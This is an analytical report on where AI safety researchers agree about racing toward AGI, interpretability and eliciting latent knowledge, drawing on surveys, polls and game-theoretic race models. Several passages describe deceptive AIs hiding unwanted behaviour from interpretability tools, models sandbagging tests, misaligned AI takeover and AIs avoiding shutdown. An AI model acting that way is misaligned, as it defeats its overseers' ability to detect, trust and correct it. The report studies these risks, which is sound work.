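# Where AI safety researchers agree and where they do not: racing toward AGI, interpretability and eliciting latent knowledge

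## The AI safety community and what agreement means

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including human extinction. It covers technical research on AI systems, policy work and campaigning. People in the field disagree about when very capable systems will arrive, how likely a disaster is, what research would help, and whether anyone should build such systems at all. Three positions nonetheless have a reputation for being uncontroversial among them: that racing toward artificial general intelligence is dangerous, that interpretability is worth pursuing, and that eliciting latent knowledge is a real and important problem.

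The reputation could be wrong. Checking it requires defining the AI safety community, which here means roughly the researchers, policy staff and advocates who work mainly on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It also requires deciding what a member must believe to count as agreeing.

### Basic concepts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the work people do. Definitions differ, and some require the system to outperform the best human scientists at research, so two people who predict different dates for AGI may be using different definitions. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than people at almost all intellectual tasks.

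Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train modern systems instead of writing rules for their behavior, and training can reward the right behavior while instilling the wrong goal. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, 2022) describes a small example from David Krueger's lab at the University of Cambridge. The lab trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the top right.

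Racing means developing AI faster or less carefully than one otherwise would, to be ahead of a rival company or country. The usual worry is that every developer would like more time for safety checks but skips some for fear that a competitor will deploy first. People often dispute whether a given company is racing, since nobody can observe how fast it would have gone without rivals.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. Anyone running a model can look at each of its artificial neurons and connections, but Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains that this does not tell them what the parts are for. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computation into pieces that people can understand. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) defines pragmatic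 interpretability as applying lightweight tools to concrete safety problems instead of aiming for complete understanding. One such tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to detect a single property from a model's internal activity.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report the information it has, even where people cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, works on a version in which a predictor models the world and acts in it, and a reporter answers questions about the information the predictor has. People can train the reporter only on answers they can judge, and on those questions a reporter that gives whatever answer a person would believe scores as well as one that gives the true answer.

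Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses "sharp left turn" to mean the point at which an AI system's capabilities start to work far outside the situations it was trained on but its alignment does not. His *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) draws an analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, but people invented condoms once they were intelligent enough. Not everyone expects AI to follow this pattern, and *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities.

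### Who belongs to the community

The AI safety community includes safety teams at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; research nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates what AI models can do; and university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Governments have also founded institutes. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, is the largest employer in the tables of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), with about 75 people. The community also includes campaign groups such as PauseAI, but their crowds remain small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) put attendance at the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026 at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

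The community's boundaries are harder to define, partly because researchers disagree about which subjects belong in it. Researchers in AI ethics study harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring tools and mass surveillance, and some of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory measured the field using a broad definition of safety research that went beyond existential risk. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024), it counted about 30,000 papers over five years, or 2% of all AI research. That is too many for the few hundred specialists in catastrophic risk to have written alone, so the count must include many other researchers' work. Semafor also noted that some in the field welcomed the broader definition and others criticized it.

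Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has a much narrower scope: technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects. It leaves out policy, strategy and work against deliberate misuse, so it does not cover people who campaign against racing toward AGI.

Company staff are the other difficult case. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, and 373 across Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic objected that even this figure "materially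 understates" the number, because safety runs through all its key teams. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at the large companies, "in some sense" work on adjusting the outputs of models in and after training. The count for a single company can triple depending on whether training a commercial product to refuse dangerous requests counts as safety research.

Sorting people by movement does not help much either. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) distinguishes "safetyists", who do research and advocacy, from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement who, it says, mainly fund such work. Yet it counts Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, among the effective altruists, and describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as close to that movement.

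How much agreement one finds depends on how the community is defined. A community that includes PauseAI but not Anthropic will be almost unanimously against racing, while one that includes Anthropic but not PauseAI will not.

### Many small programs

Larsen and Lifland's overview gives the best picture of the technical side of AI safety in 2022. They spent about 75 hours on it because there was no good account of who was doing what and why. Their table has 24 entries, and most of the groups in it were small enough to fit in a classroom.

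| Program | What it worked on | Staff in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Interpretability; making language models helpful, honest and harmless | About 35 technical staff |
| OpenAI | Learning from human feedback, then using AI to do alignment research | About 30 on alignment |
| DeepMind | Many topics, including debate as a way of supervising AI | 20–25 on alignment |
| Redwood Research | Interpretability; training models never to produce a given kind of output | 12–15 |
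| MIRI | Mathematics of goals, agency and optimization | 11 |
| ARC | ELK; testing whether models could seek power | 3 |
| Encultured | A video game as a test environment for AI | About 3 |
| Externalized reasoning oversight | Keeping a model's reasoning in readable language | About 1, for a summer |

Larsen and Lifland attributed much of the difference between programs to how hard people think alignment is and whether they think people should solve it directly or build AI that helps solve it. They also distinguished conceptual work, where they put MIRI and ARC, from experiments on existing systems, where they put OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood. Larsen, who wrote most of the text, put the risk of existential catastrophe from AGI at around 70% and the median time until AGI at about ten years, while Lifland put them at about 45% and 25 to 30 years.

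The field has grown a good deal since 2022. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that it had about 400 full-time equivalents that year, 300 of them technical, and about 1,100 in 2025, 600 of them technical. These numbers are rough. They are based on team pages, LinkedIn and published output, followed by what the analysis calls an intuitive guess. One commenter noted that its estimates for past years keep rising, which suggests that the true figure for 2025 was 50% higher or even double. Interpretability was among the three largest technical categories by then. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* sorts the technical work of 2025 into about 70 research agendas and estimates growth at around 20% a year. Some of the programs from 2022 are gone. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed in 2024, and the headcount now lists MIRI as an advocacy organization.

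AI safety has many research agendas and few people working on each, so most researchers who endorse an agenda have never worked on it. For example, a mathematician at MIRI who called interpretability valuable in 2022 was judging a field they didn't work in.

### Four things that agreement can mean

"Researchers agree on X" can mean at least four things. The weakest is that X is worth some effort. A stronger claim is that X is important, meaning that solving it would greatly reduce the expected harm. A third is that X is tractable, meaning that a given amount of effort would produce a lot of progress. The strongest is that X is enough, meaning that success at X would make advanced AI safe without another breakthrough.

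People can accept any of the first three without accepting the last, and a problem can be extremely important but intractable. Whether work is "worth doing" also depends on how much effort is already going into it. In a field of 300 technical researchers, almost any serious idea deserves one more person. Someone can easily agree with that, but might answer differently if asked to give up staff or funding for it.

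In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares "full-throatedly endorse[s] humanity putting more effort into" interpretability. But he says it would solve the hard part of alignment only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after a sharp left turn, the AI's design made it unusually easy to aim at a chosen goal, and the tools gave an understanding deep enough to do the aiming. He is skeptical of all three, and expects interpretability to serve as a "force-multiplier" for some other plan that does not yet exist. Soares would therefore answer yes if a survey asked whether interpretability deserves more work, and no if it asked whether interpretability will be enough.

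### What counts as evidence

Claims about agreement rest on four main kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness.

- Surveys put one question to many people and yield proportions, but the proportions depend on who replied and on how the question defined its terms.
- Interviews bring out reasons and qualifications, but they usually involve too few people to show how common a view is.
- Joint statements prove that named people will stand behind a sentence in public, but reveal nothing about the matters that the drafters left out so that everyone could sign.
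- An absence of published criticism shows that few people have written objections down, but not whether the rest agree or have never looked.

People who sign the same statement about AI risk can still disagree about racing. Many people in the field signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But Max Tegmark, in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, sees the community splitting into two camps. One thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, while the other thinks nobody should race to build it.

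The wiki page *AI safety field consensus* proposes another approach, which is to look for claims that Yudkowsky, Amodei, Paul Christiano, Robin Hanson, Rohin Shah and Wei Dai all accept. These six differ so widely that anything they agree on would be worth knowing. The page's list of agreed claims includes the orthogonality thesis (that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal) and the claim that AGI is possible in principle, but nothing on racing, interpretability or ELK. Most of its entries concern what advanced AI would be like, and people who agree about that can still disagree about what to do.

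### The three claims

Many people could agree that racing toward AGI is dangerous and still draw opposite conclusions about what to do. Someone in Tegmark's first camp may think the race is dangerous but believe that a careful company does more good at the front of it than outside it. The claim could guide what people do only if they also agreed that joining the race makes things worse, and it is much more doubtful that they agree on that.

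The claim that interpretability is worth pursuing uses the weakest of the four senses, so it should be the easiest to confirm. But in 2022 Larsen thought Anthropic's interpretability work would probably not scale to AGI, and wanted the company to publish less of it because the findings could also help people build more capable systems.

Calling ELK a real and important problem means that it would arise in the systems people actually build and that solving it would prevent a lot of harm. It doesn't imply that anyone can solve it. Larsen ranked ELK among the most promising approaches to alignment but doubted whether a solution exists even in theory. Soares went further in his objection, expecting a tool for reading an AI's knowledge to fail at the sharp left turn, when the AI begins to think in concepts that are new to the tool.

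## What surveys and interviews have found

Since 2022, several groups have surveyed people who work on AI safety, mostly to find out which risks and research areas deserve more money. Their results cover interpretability fairly well, and one survey includes ratings of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). None of the groups asked whether racing toward AGI is bad, so evidence about that has to come from related questions.

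The samples are small. Only eight people rated the importance of ELK.

### Ratings of interpretability and ELK

The best source on both subjects is a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 areas of technical research and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Most of those invited had written papers that the list gave as examples. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people took part, or about one in ten. They rated only the categories they knew, so most areas got fewer than ten ratings. The list ran from ELK to data center security and the theory of deep learning, and some of the respondents probably don't work mainly on preventing severe harm.

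Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about an area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

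The bar for severe harm is far below extinction, so someone who expects interpretability to fail against superintelligence could still give it a 5 for preventing serious accidents. A low tractability score might only mean that the rater thought $10 million was too little. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question.

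| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Combined variance | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 0.29 | 6 |
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | Not given | 12 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 0.44 | 13 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | Not given | 39 |
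| Developmental interpretability | 3.75 (8) | 3.29 (7) | Not given | 50 |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) | 1.92 | 55 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 2.56 | 60 |

Respondents rated some kinds of interpretability work much higher than others. Applied interpretability ranked 13th and was among the five areas where respondents agreed most. Feature and circuit analysis, which looks for the individual concepts a model represents and the connections between them, ranked 60th. It is close to the core of mechanistic interpretability, and respondents disagreed more about only one other area.

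The variances in the table measure how far individual ratings spread around their average, and the combined figure is the mean of the variances for importance and tractability. Since every rating was a whole number, the average and variance together are enough to work out roughly what people answered. On the importance of applied interpretability, the eight raters must have given four 5s, three 4s and a 3. On the importance of circuit analysis, the seven ratings averaged 3.43 and were either 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 or 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5, 5. Either way, four or five raters thought circuit analysis was important, two or three thought it wasn't, and nobody was neutral.

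How much could such averages have moved if other people had happened to reply? The usual measure is the standard error, the square root of the variance divided by the number of ratings:

- For applied interpretability, √(0.55 / 8) ≈ 0.26.
- For circuit analysis, √(2.95 / 7) ≈ 0.65.

As a rule of thumb, the average in the wider group lies within two standard errors of the sample's average. This puts the importance of applied interpretability between about 3.9 and 4.9, and that of circuit analysis anywhere from 2.1 to 4.7. These ranges overlap a good deal. The gap between the two averages is 0.95, and its own standard error is about 0.70 if different people rated the two areas, so the gap could easily be luck. (If the same people rated both, as seems likely, the right calculation needs each person's pair of scores.)

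The difference in spread is somewhat better evidence than the difference in averages, since the variance for circuit analysis is more than five times as large as for the other area. But these two areas come from opposite ends of a list of 76, and with so few raters per area, some variances will be very large or very small by chance.

Standard errors also don't account for the roughly 460 people who didn't reply. O'Brien and colleagues note that the survey was anonymous, so they could not check whether respondents favored their own fields. If they did, interpretability's scores are probably too high, since people rated the categories they had expertise in. The division over circuit analysis is more interesting because it arose among people who consider themselves knowledgeable about the subject.

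The survey supports the claim that ELK is important, but less strongly than its score of 4.25 suggests, because respondents rated many areas as important. Of the 76 areas, 40 averaged 4 or more for importance, and 18 scored higher than ELK. ELK's tractability score of 3.25 is barely above neutral. O'Brien and colleagues put ELK among eight areas that are highly important but not tractable at the scale of $10 million over two years, and think these probably need larger programs lasting several years. ELK is not on their list of the areas with the most agreement or their list of those with the most disagreement.

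The survey also covered "Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities," which includes catching models that deliberately do badly on tests. Like ELK, this involves finding something a model has but doesn't show. Sixteen people rated the area, more than any other in the survey, and gave it about the same importance as ELK. But they scored its tractability a full point higher, and their ratings had the lowest combined variance on the published list. Researchers seem fairly confident that money would help people find hidden abilities, but unsure whether it would help with ELK.

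### Whether a deceptive AI could fool the tools

In the summer of 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, ran two rounds of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum. The second round, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, included the statement "Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools". CaML suggested that an AI might, for example, spread a behavior across several redundant pathways or move it into a form that the tools don't capture.

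Among forum users, 84% agreed, the second most lopsided result of the round. CaML had also put the statement to a panel of 14 researchers, who were evenly split. Their average was +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The standard error is about 0.7, so the average is indistinguishable from zero.

Neither the voters nor the panel represents AI safety researchers very well. Anyone with a forum account could vote, and CaML advertised the polls to readers of Astral Codex Ten and LessWrong. The 15 statements drew 1,444 votes, an average of fewer than 100 each. The panel leaned toward people who work on suffering, a point CaML accepted after one commenter counted about five members who worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience and at least two others with a strong interest in preventing suffering.

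The wording of the poll statements is also a problem. Voters were instructed to assume a period of about two years unless a statement specified otherwise, and to treat their level of agreement as a probability. One voter complained under *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* that their answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on the definitions. Another had changed an answer considerably after a comment clarified the question. On the interpretability statement, one panelist thought that deceptive AIs would evade the tools only if developers put models under strong training pressure or gave them a lot of control over training. Two people who agreed about everything else could vote in opposite directions if only one of them assumed such pressure.

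The 84% result is compatible with the claim that interpretability is worth pursuing. People may expect a capable deceiver to beat the tools and still want them for ordinary models, or for catching early, clumsy attempts at deception. The vote is evidence against the stronger view that interpretability would be enough.

DeepMind researchers drew a similar distinction in 2022. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports how eight members of the company's alignment team responded to 43 arguments by Yudkowsky that AGI would end in catastrophe. One argument was that discovering a model's plan to kill everyone would not tell anyone how to build a stronger model without such a plan. The four members who commented all mostly agreed, but they also thought the discovery would help, for example by making cooperation easier. One wrote that it would "massively" change the conversation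 about extinction risk. Another argument was that nobody can give a model particular inner properties or verify that it has them. Two members mostly disagreed because interpretability might provide a way. The implications the team listed included continuing and expanding its mechanistic interpretability work.

The organizers found that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered for the risk. They concluded that they should have scored agreement and importance separately. One organizer later wrote that they had hoped other groups would run the same survey, but that none seemed to have done so, and that they hadn't repeated it at DeepMind either.

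### Priorities and the state of the field

The most recent survey of prominent people in the field dates from February 2026. Attendees filled it in before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders of work on extinction risk. Fifty-nine attendees let the organizers publish their answers. Some readers objected that the guest list favored one circle of organizations.

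The attendees' median estimate of the chance that humanity will go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Some of the spread comes from the word "disempowerment". One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Attendees agreed more about timing. Their median estimate of the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving was 2033, with AGI defined as AI that could do more than 90% of 2025's jobs better and more cheaply than people.

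The organizers also asked which of 14 fields most needed significantly more resources, and let people choose up to three. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States led the list. Interpretability and ELK both fall within technical research. The question was about additional resources, so a respondent who considers interpretability essential could still reasonably leave it out because companies already pay for it.

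The same goes for the question about broad categories of risk. Respondents leaned very slightly toward spending less on the risk of misaligned AI taking over, with an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2. Those who expected AGI by 2032 wanted more spending on it, while those who expected AGI later wanted less. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power.

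Attendees also wrote memos before the meeting, and the organizers picked out common themes. In the memos, attendees broadly agreed that the field lacks talented people more than money. They also agreed that existing safety frameworks and evaluations are necessary but don't go far enough, and that the dangers of AI that obeys its owners deserve much more attention. They disagreed about how well alignment is going, and about whether using AI to do alignment research is a real strategy or just a hope. The second disagreement matters for interpretability and ELK because both are possible ways to check alignment research done by AI.

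In 2024, the software company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers. Its *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that they did not think the field was on track to solve alignment, and that they generally rejected the idea that people should avoid alignment research if it might advance AI capabilities. They also wrongly expected the rest of the community to see safety and capabilities work as incompatible. If researchers can misjudge their colleagues on such a basic question, a view's reputation as uncontroversial is weak evidence that people hold it.

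*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 loosely structured conversations about what will happen with AI and what people should do about it. A handful of interviewees thought people in AI safety already spend too much time on such questions. Its author warns that the counts of people who expressed each view are minimums, because many topics came up in only some of the interviews. If five people expressed a view, the other twelve did not necessarily disagree. The write-up came one to four months after most of the interviews and a year after one of them.

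### Questions close to racing

The June 2026 round of CaML's polls touched on racing only indirectly. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked whether competition in "multipolar" worlds, where power stays divided among several actors, would destroy more than 90% of the value that would otherwise survive. One voter cited models of AI races in which the players cut corners on safety even though they bear much of the risk themselves. But the poll statement covers any kind of competition, including competition between AI systems after AGI exists. The Summit survey had no option for slowing AI down. One respondent wrote that they would have made a slowdown or pause its own category and given it "much more".

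For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, invited 92 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society to respond to 50 statements about what the companies should do. Fifty-one replied, a much higher response rate than IAPS got. The participants who agreed to be named include Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement.

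Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*, give the full wording of the statements. Four of them bear on racing:

| What AGI companies should do | Agree | Disagree | Mean (−2 to +2) | Standard error | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause development on detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92.2% | 3.9% | 1.61 | 0.12 | 51 |
| Avoid releasing models in ways likely to create hype about AGI | 86.3% | 2.0% | 1.18 | 0.10 | 51 |
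| Increase the computing power for their largest training runs only gradually | 80.4% | 3.9% | 1.16 | 0.13 | 51 |
| Not deploy models much more capable than any that exist | 56.8% | 16.2% | 0.64 | 0.20 | 37 |

The last statement, which would most directly stop a company from pulling ahead, drew the highest rate of disagreement in the survey. Nearly everyone endorsed pausing when something dangerous is found, but far fewer endorsed a rule against releasing a big improvement. The gap between the two statements is about 0.97, roughly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

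Company employees were also less supportive of pausing than the others, at 1.36 against 1.91, though no difference between sectors on any single statement was statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement on all the statements. They never specified when companies should adopt each practice, so some respondents may have been thinking of the next year and others of the final approach to AGI. The pause statement also doesn't specify which capabilities are dangerous enough to warrant a pause, so a company could sincerely endorse it and keep racing because it judges that it has not reached them.

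The year before, DeepMind's team was divided over Yudkowsky's claim that the world can't just decide not to build AGI, which was among the most controversial of the 43 claims. Three of the four members who commented called it unclear, and the fourth mostly disagreed. One of the four thought that worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that an agreement among Western companies seemed feasible and might provide enough time.

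Two informal polls come closest to measuring views on racing directly. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* offered users of the Effective Altruism Forum 21 positions, from subsidizing superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. Of the 39 people who voted, 13% wanted nobody to ever build AGI, 26% wanted some form of pause now, and 21% wanted a pause after a particular event or threshold. Another 31% preferred other regulation. Only 5% wanted to speed AI up, and they favored doing so in a relatively safe American company.

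A second question, about what individuals may do, drew 27 votes. Between 67% and 74% thought it acceptable to work at an AI company in some role, and about half of those thought jobs advancing capabilities were acceptable too. Many of these voters evidently saw no contradiction between wanting strong restrictions on AI and letting people work for the companies building it. The poll's author noted that the first question was about what would be best and the second about what is permissible, which could explain some of the gap.

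*Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, a similar exercise by the same author, was online by August 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment debate takes place. About 30 people voted on each position separately. A global pause starting now got the strongest support, a pause by one country alone got almost none, and voters strongly opposed never building AGI. These are tiny groups of volunteers, so the percentages are worth very little. But support for a joint pause was much stronger than for a lone one, and GovAI's question about pausing dangerous development could not have shown this difference because it left out what competitors would do.

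A much larger petition shows the same contrast. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", which urges Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories include Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the statement says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder article also notes that comments published with the signatures show substantial disagreement among signatories. Because the petition counts only supporters, it doesn't show what share of employees would have refused to sign.

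A proper survey of employees at the leading AI companies may still come. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal, suggests asking them whether they would publicly pledge to stop work if enough colleagues at every leading company did the same, and asking those who decline what is holding them back. The answers would reveal more about racing than any poll so far, because respondents who agreed would have to give something up.

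### Experts outside the community

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), published in September with support from the Future of Life Institute, is the newest survey to weigh the race against its risks. It covers national security professionals, including retired senior officers and former under secretaries, rather than AI safety researchers. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. This is close to the question that nobody has asked the AI safety community. But "at or above" combines people who think the risk is just acceptable with people who think it is too high.

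AI experts in general can share the AI safety community's worries without knowing its arguments. The Right Questions (2026), a site with scripts for videos about AI risk, cites a 2025 survey of 111 technical AI experts in which 78% said that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic outcomes. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down. That idea is much older and better known than eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), so most of the 111 would probably have needed an explanation of ELK before they could say whether it matters.

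## The case against racing toward AGI

People who oppose racing make three arguments. Competition pushes developers to cut corners on safety. If nobody can control the resulting system, whoever builds it first loses along with everyone else. Even a controllable system might lead to war, or give one company or government too much power.

Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others, and they don't all recommend the same thing. For example, a developer so far ahead that it has no close rivals should be fairly welcome to someone who worries only about corner-cutting but alarming to someone who worries about concentrated power.

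### Competition and safety

Suppose a company could spend three more months testing a model before releasing it. The company alone would bear the losses from the delay, since customers and staff may leave for a rival. But it would get only part of the benefit, because preventing a disaster protects everyone, and a rival that skips the tests might cause the same disaster anyway. Every company can therefore want all of them to test for longer and still refuse to do it alone.

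Some people inside the companies describe their own situation this way. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition by employees of AI companies, and wrote in a comment that the world is in a "deadly race" that no actor is willing to leave unilaterally.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to countries. It assumes each country wants to maximize its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for the sake of alignment then becomes less secure if its rival carries on, so both keep alignment work to a minimum. But this measure of security leaves out the harm a misaligned system would do, which makes the conclusion almost automatic. A more informative model would give the countries a reason to be careful and show whether they race anyway.

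### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

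A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range μ determines how much skill matters. When μ is large, the most capable team usually wins whatever the others do, so skimping on safety gains a team very little.

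In the first case, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They are all in the same position, so we assume they all choose the same *s*. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. When it wins instead of a rival, it expects *s* instead of *s*(1 − *e*), which is an improvement of *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
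- It was going to win anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to succeed by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

Teams keep lowering their safety as long as the gain is larger than the loss. They stop when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, or *s* = μ/(*ne*). Safety can't exceed 1, so the equilibrium is

*s* = min(1, μ/(*ne*)),

which matches the formula that Armstrong and his co-authors give. With μ = *e* = 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose *s* = 0.2 and face an 80% chance.

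The race makes the teams themselves worse off. If two teams both chose total safety, each would win half the time and succeed whenever it won, for an expected utility of 0.5. In equilibrium each gets only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With five teams, the race reduces each team's expected utility from 0.2 to 0.04. Every team would be better off under an enforced agreement to be careful, but none gains by being careful alone.

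A race can be safe in this model. If μ is at least *ne*, teams take full precautions while still competing as hard as they can. Two teams with μ = 1 reach this point if their enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested building trust between teams, sharing technology and encouraging teams to merge.

Their most surprising result was about information. They also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability ("private" information) and for teams that know everyone's ("public" information). For μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

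| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second-best team, and it takes very few when that lead is small. Public information is safer than private information in the lower two rows, but this can reverse when enmity is high or skill matters more.

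### What the result depends on

The argument depends heavily on the assumptions that the team with the highest score always wins, that teams choose their safety level only once, and that precautions never help a team win.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the first of these. In their model of two competing states, better performance only raises the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter *m*, called decisiveness. If one state is ahead by 0.5, its chance of winning is about 62% at *m* = 1 and over 99% at *m* = 10. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, but that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. The 2013 warning about information therefore seems to hold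 only for highly decisive races, while the basic worry about competition also applies to less decisive ones.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it. When the risk is low, both firms race in the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. At intermediate risk, there is also an equilibrium in which the firms hold each other to a safe pace, and at high risk, only that one remains. So competition does not always lead to a race, even without government intervention.

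This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the firms care only about their own profits. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced together and by 10% if they kept pace with safety research. If the hazard from racing is constant, they do better by racing together unless that hazard exceeds 10% a year. A risk "low" enough for the firms to prefer racing could be far higher than the public would accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

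They also found that restraint becomes harder when firms can hide their progress until they release a product, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The 2013 result on information points the opposite way, but Armstrong and colleagues studied how teams use knowledge of each other's strength when they choose only once. If teams can choose repeatedly, that knowledge also lets them detect and respond to a rival that speeds up. Real companies release new models every few months, so the repeated version looks closer to their situation.

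A commenter in *AI arms race* on LessWrong objected to the assumption that precautions never help a team win, pointing out that AI needs some kinds of safety to be effective in the real world at all. That seems right, and it narrows the argument. Companies will pay for safety work that improves their products with or without a race, so competition mainly threatens work that customers wouldn't notice, such as testing for rare but catastrophic failures.

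It is also unclear whether people behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Unsafe development paid more and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one, but it added to the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

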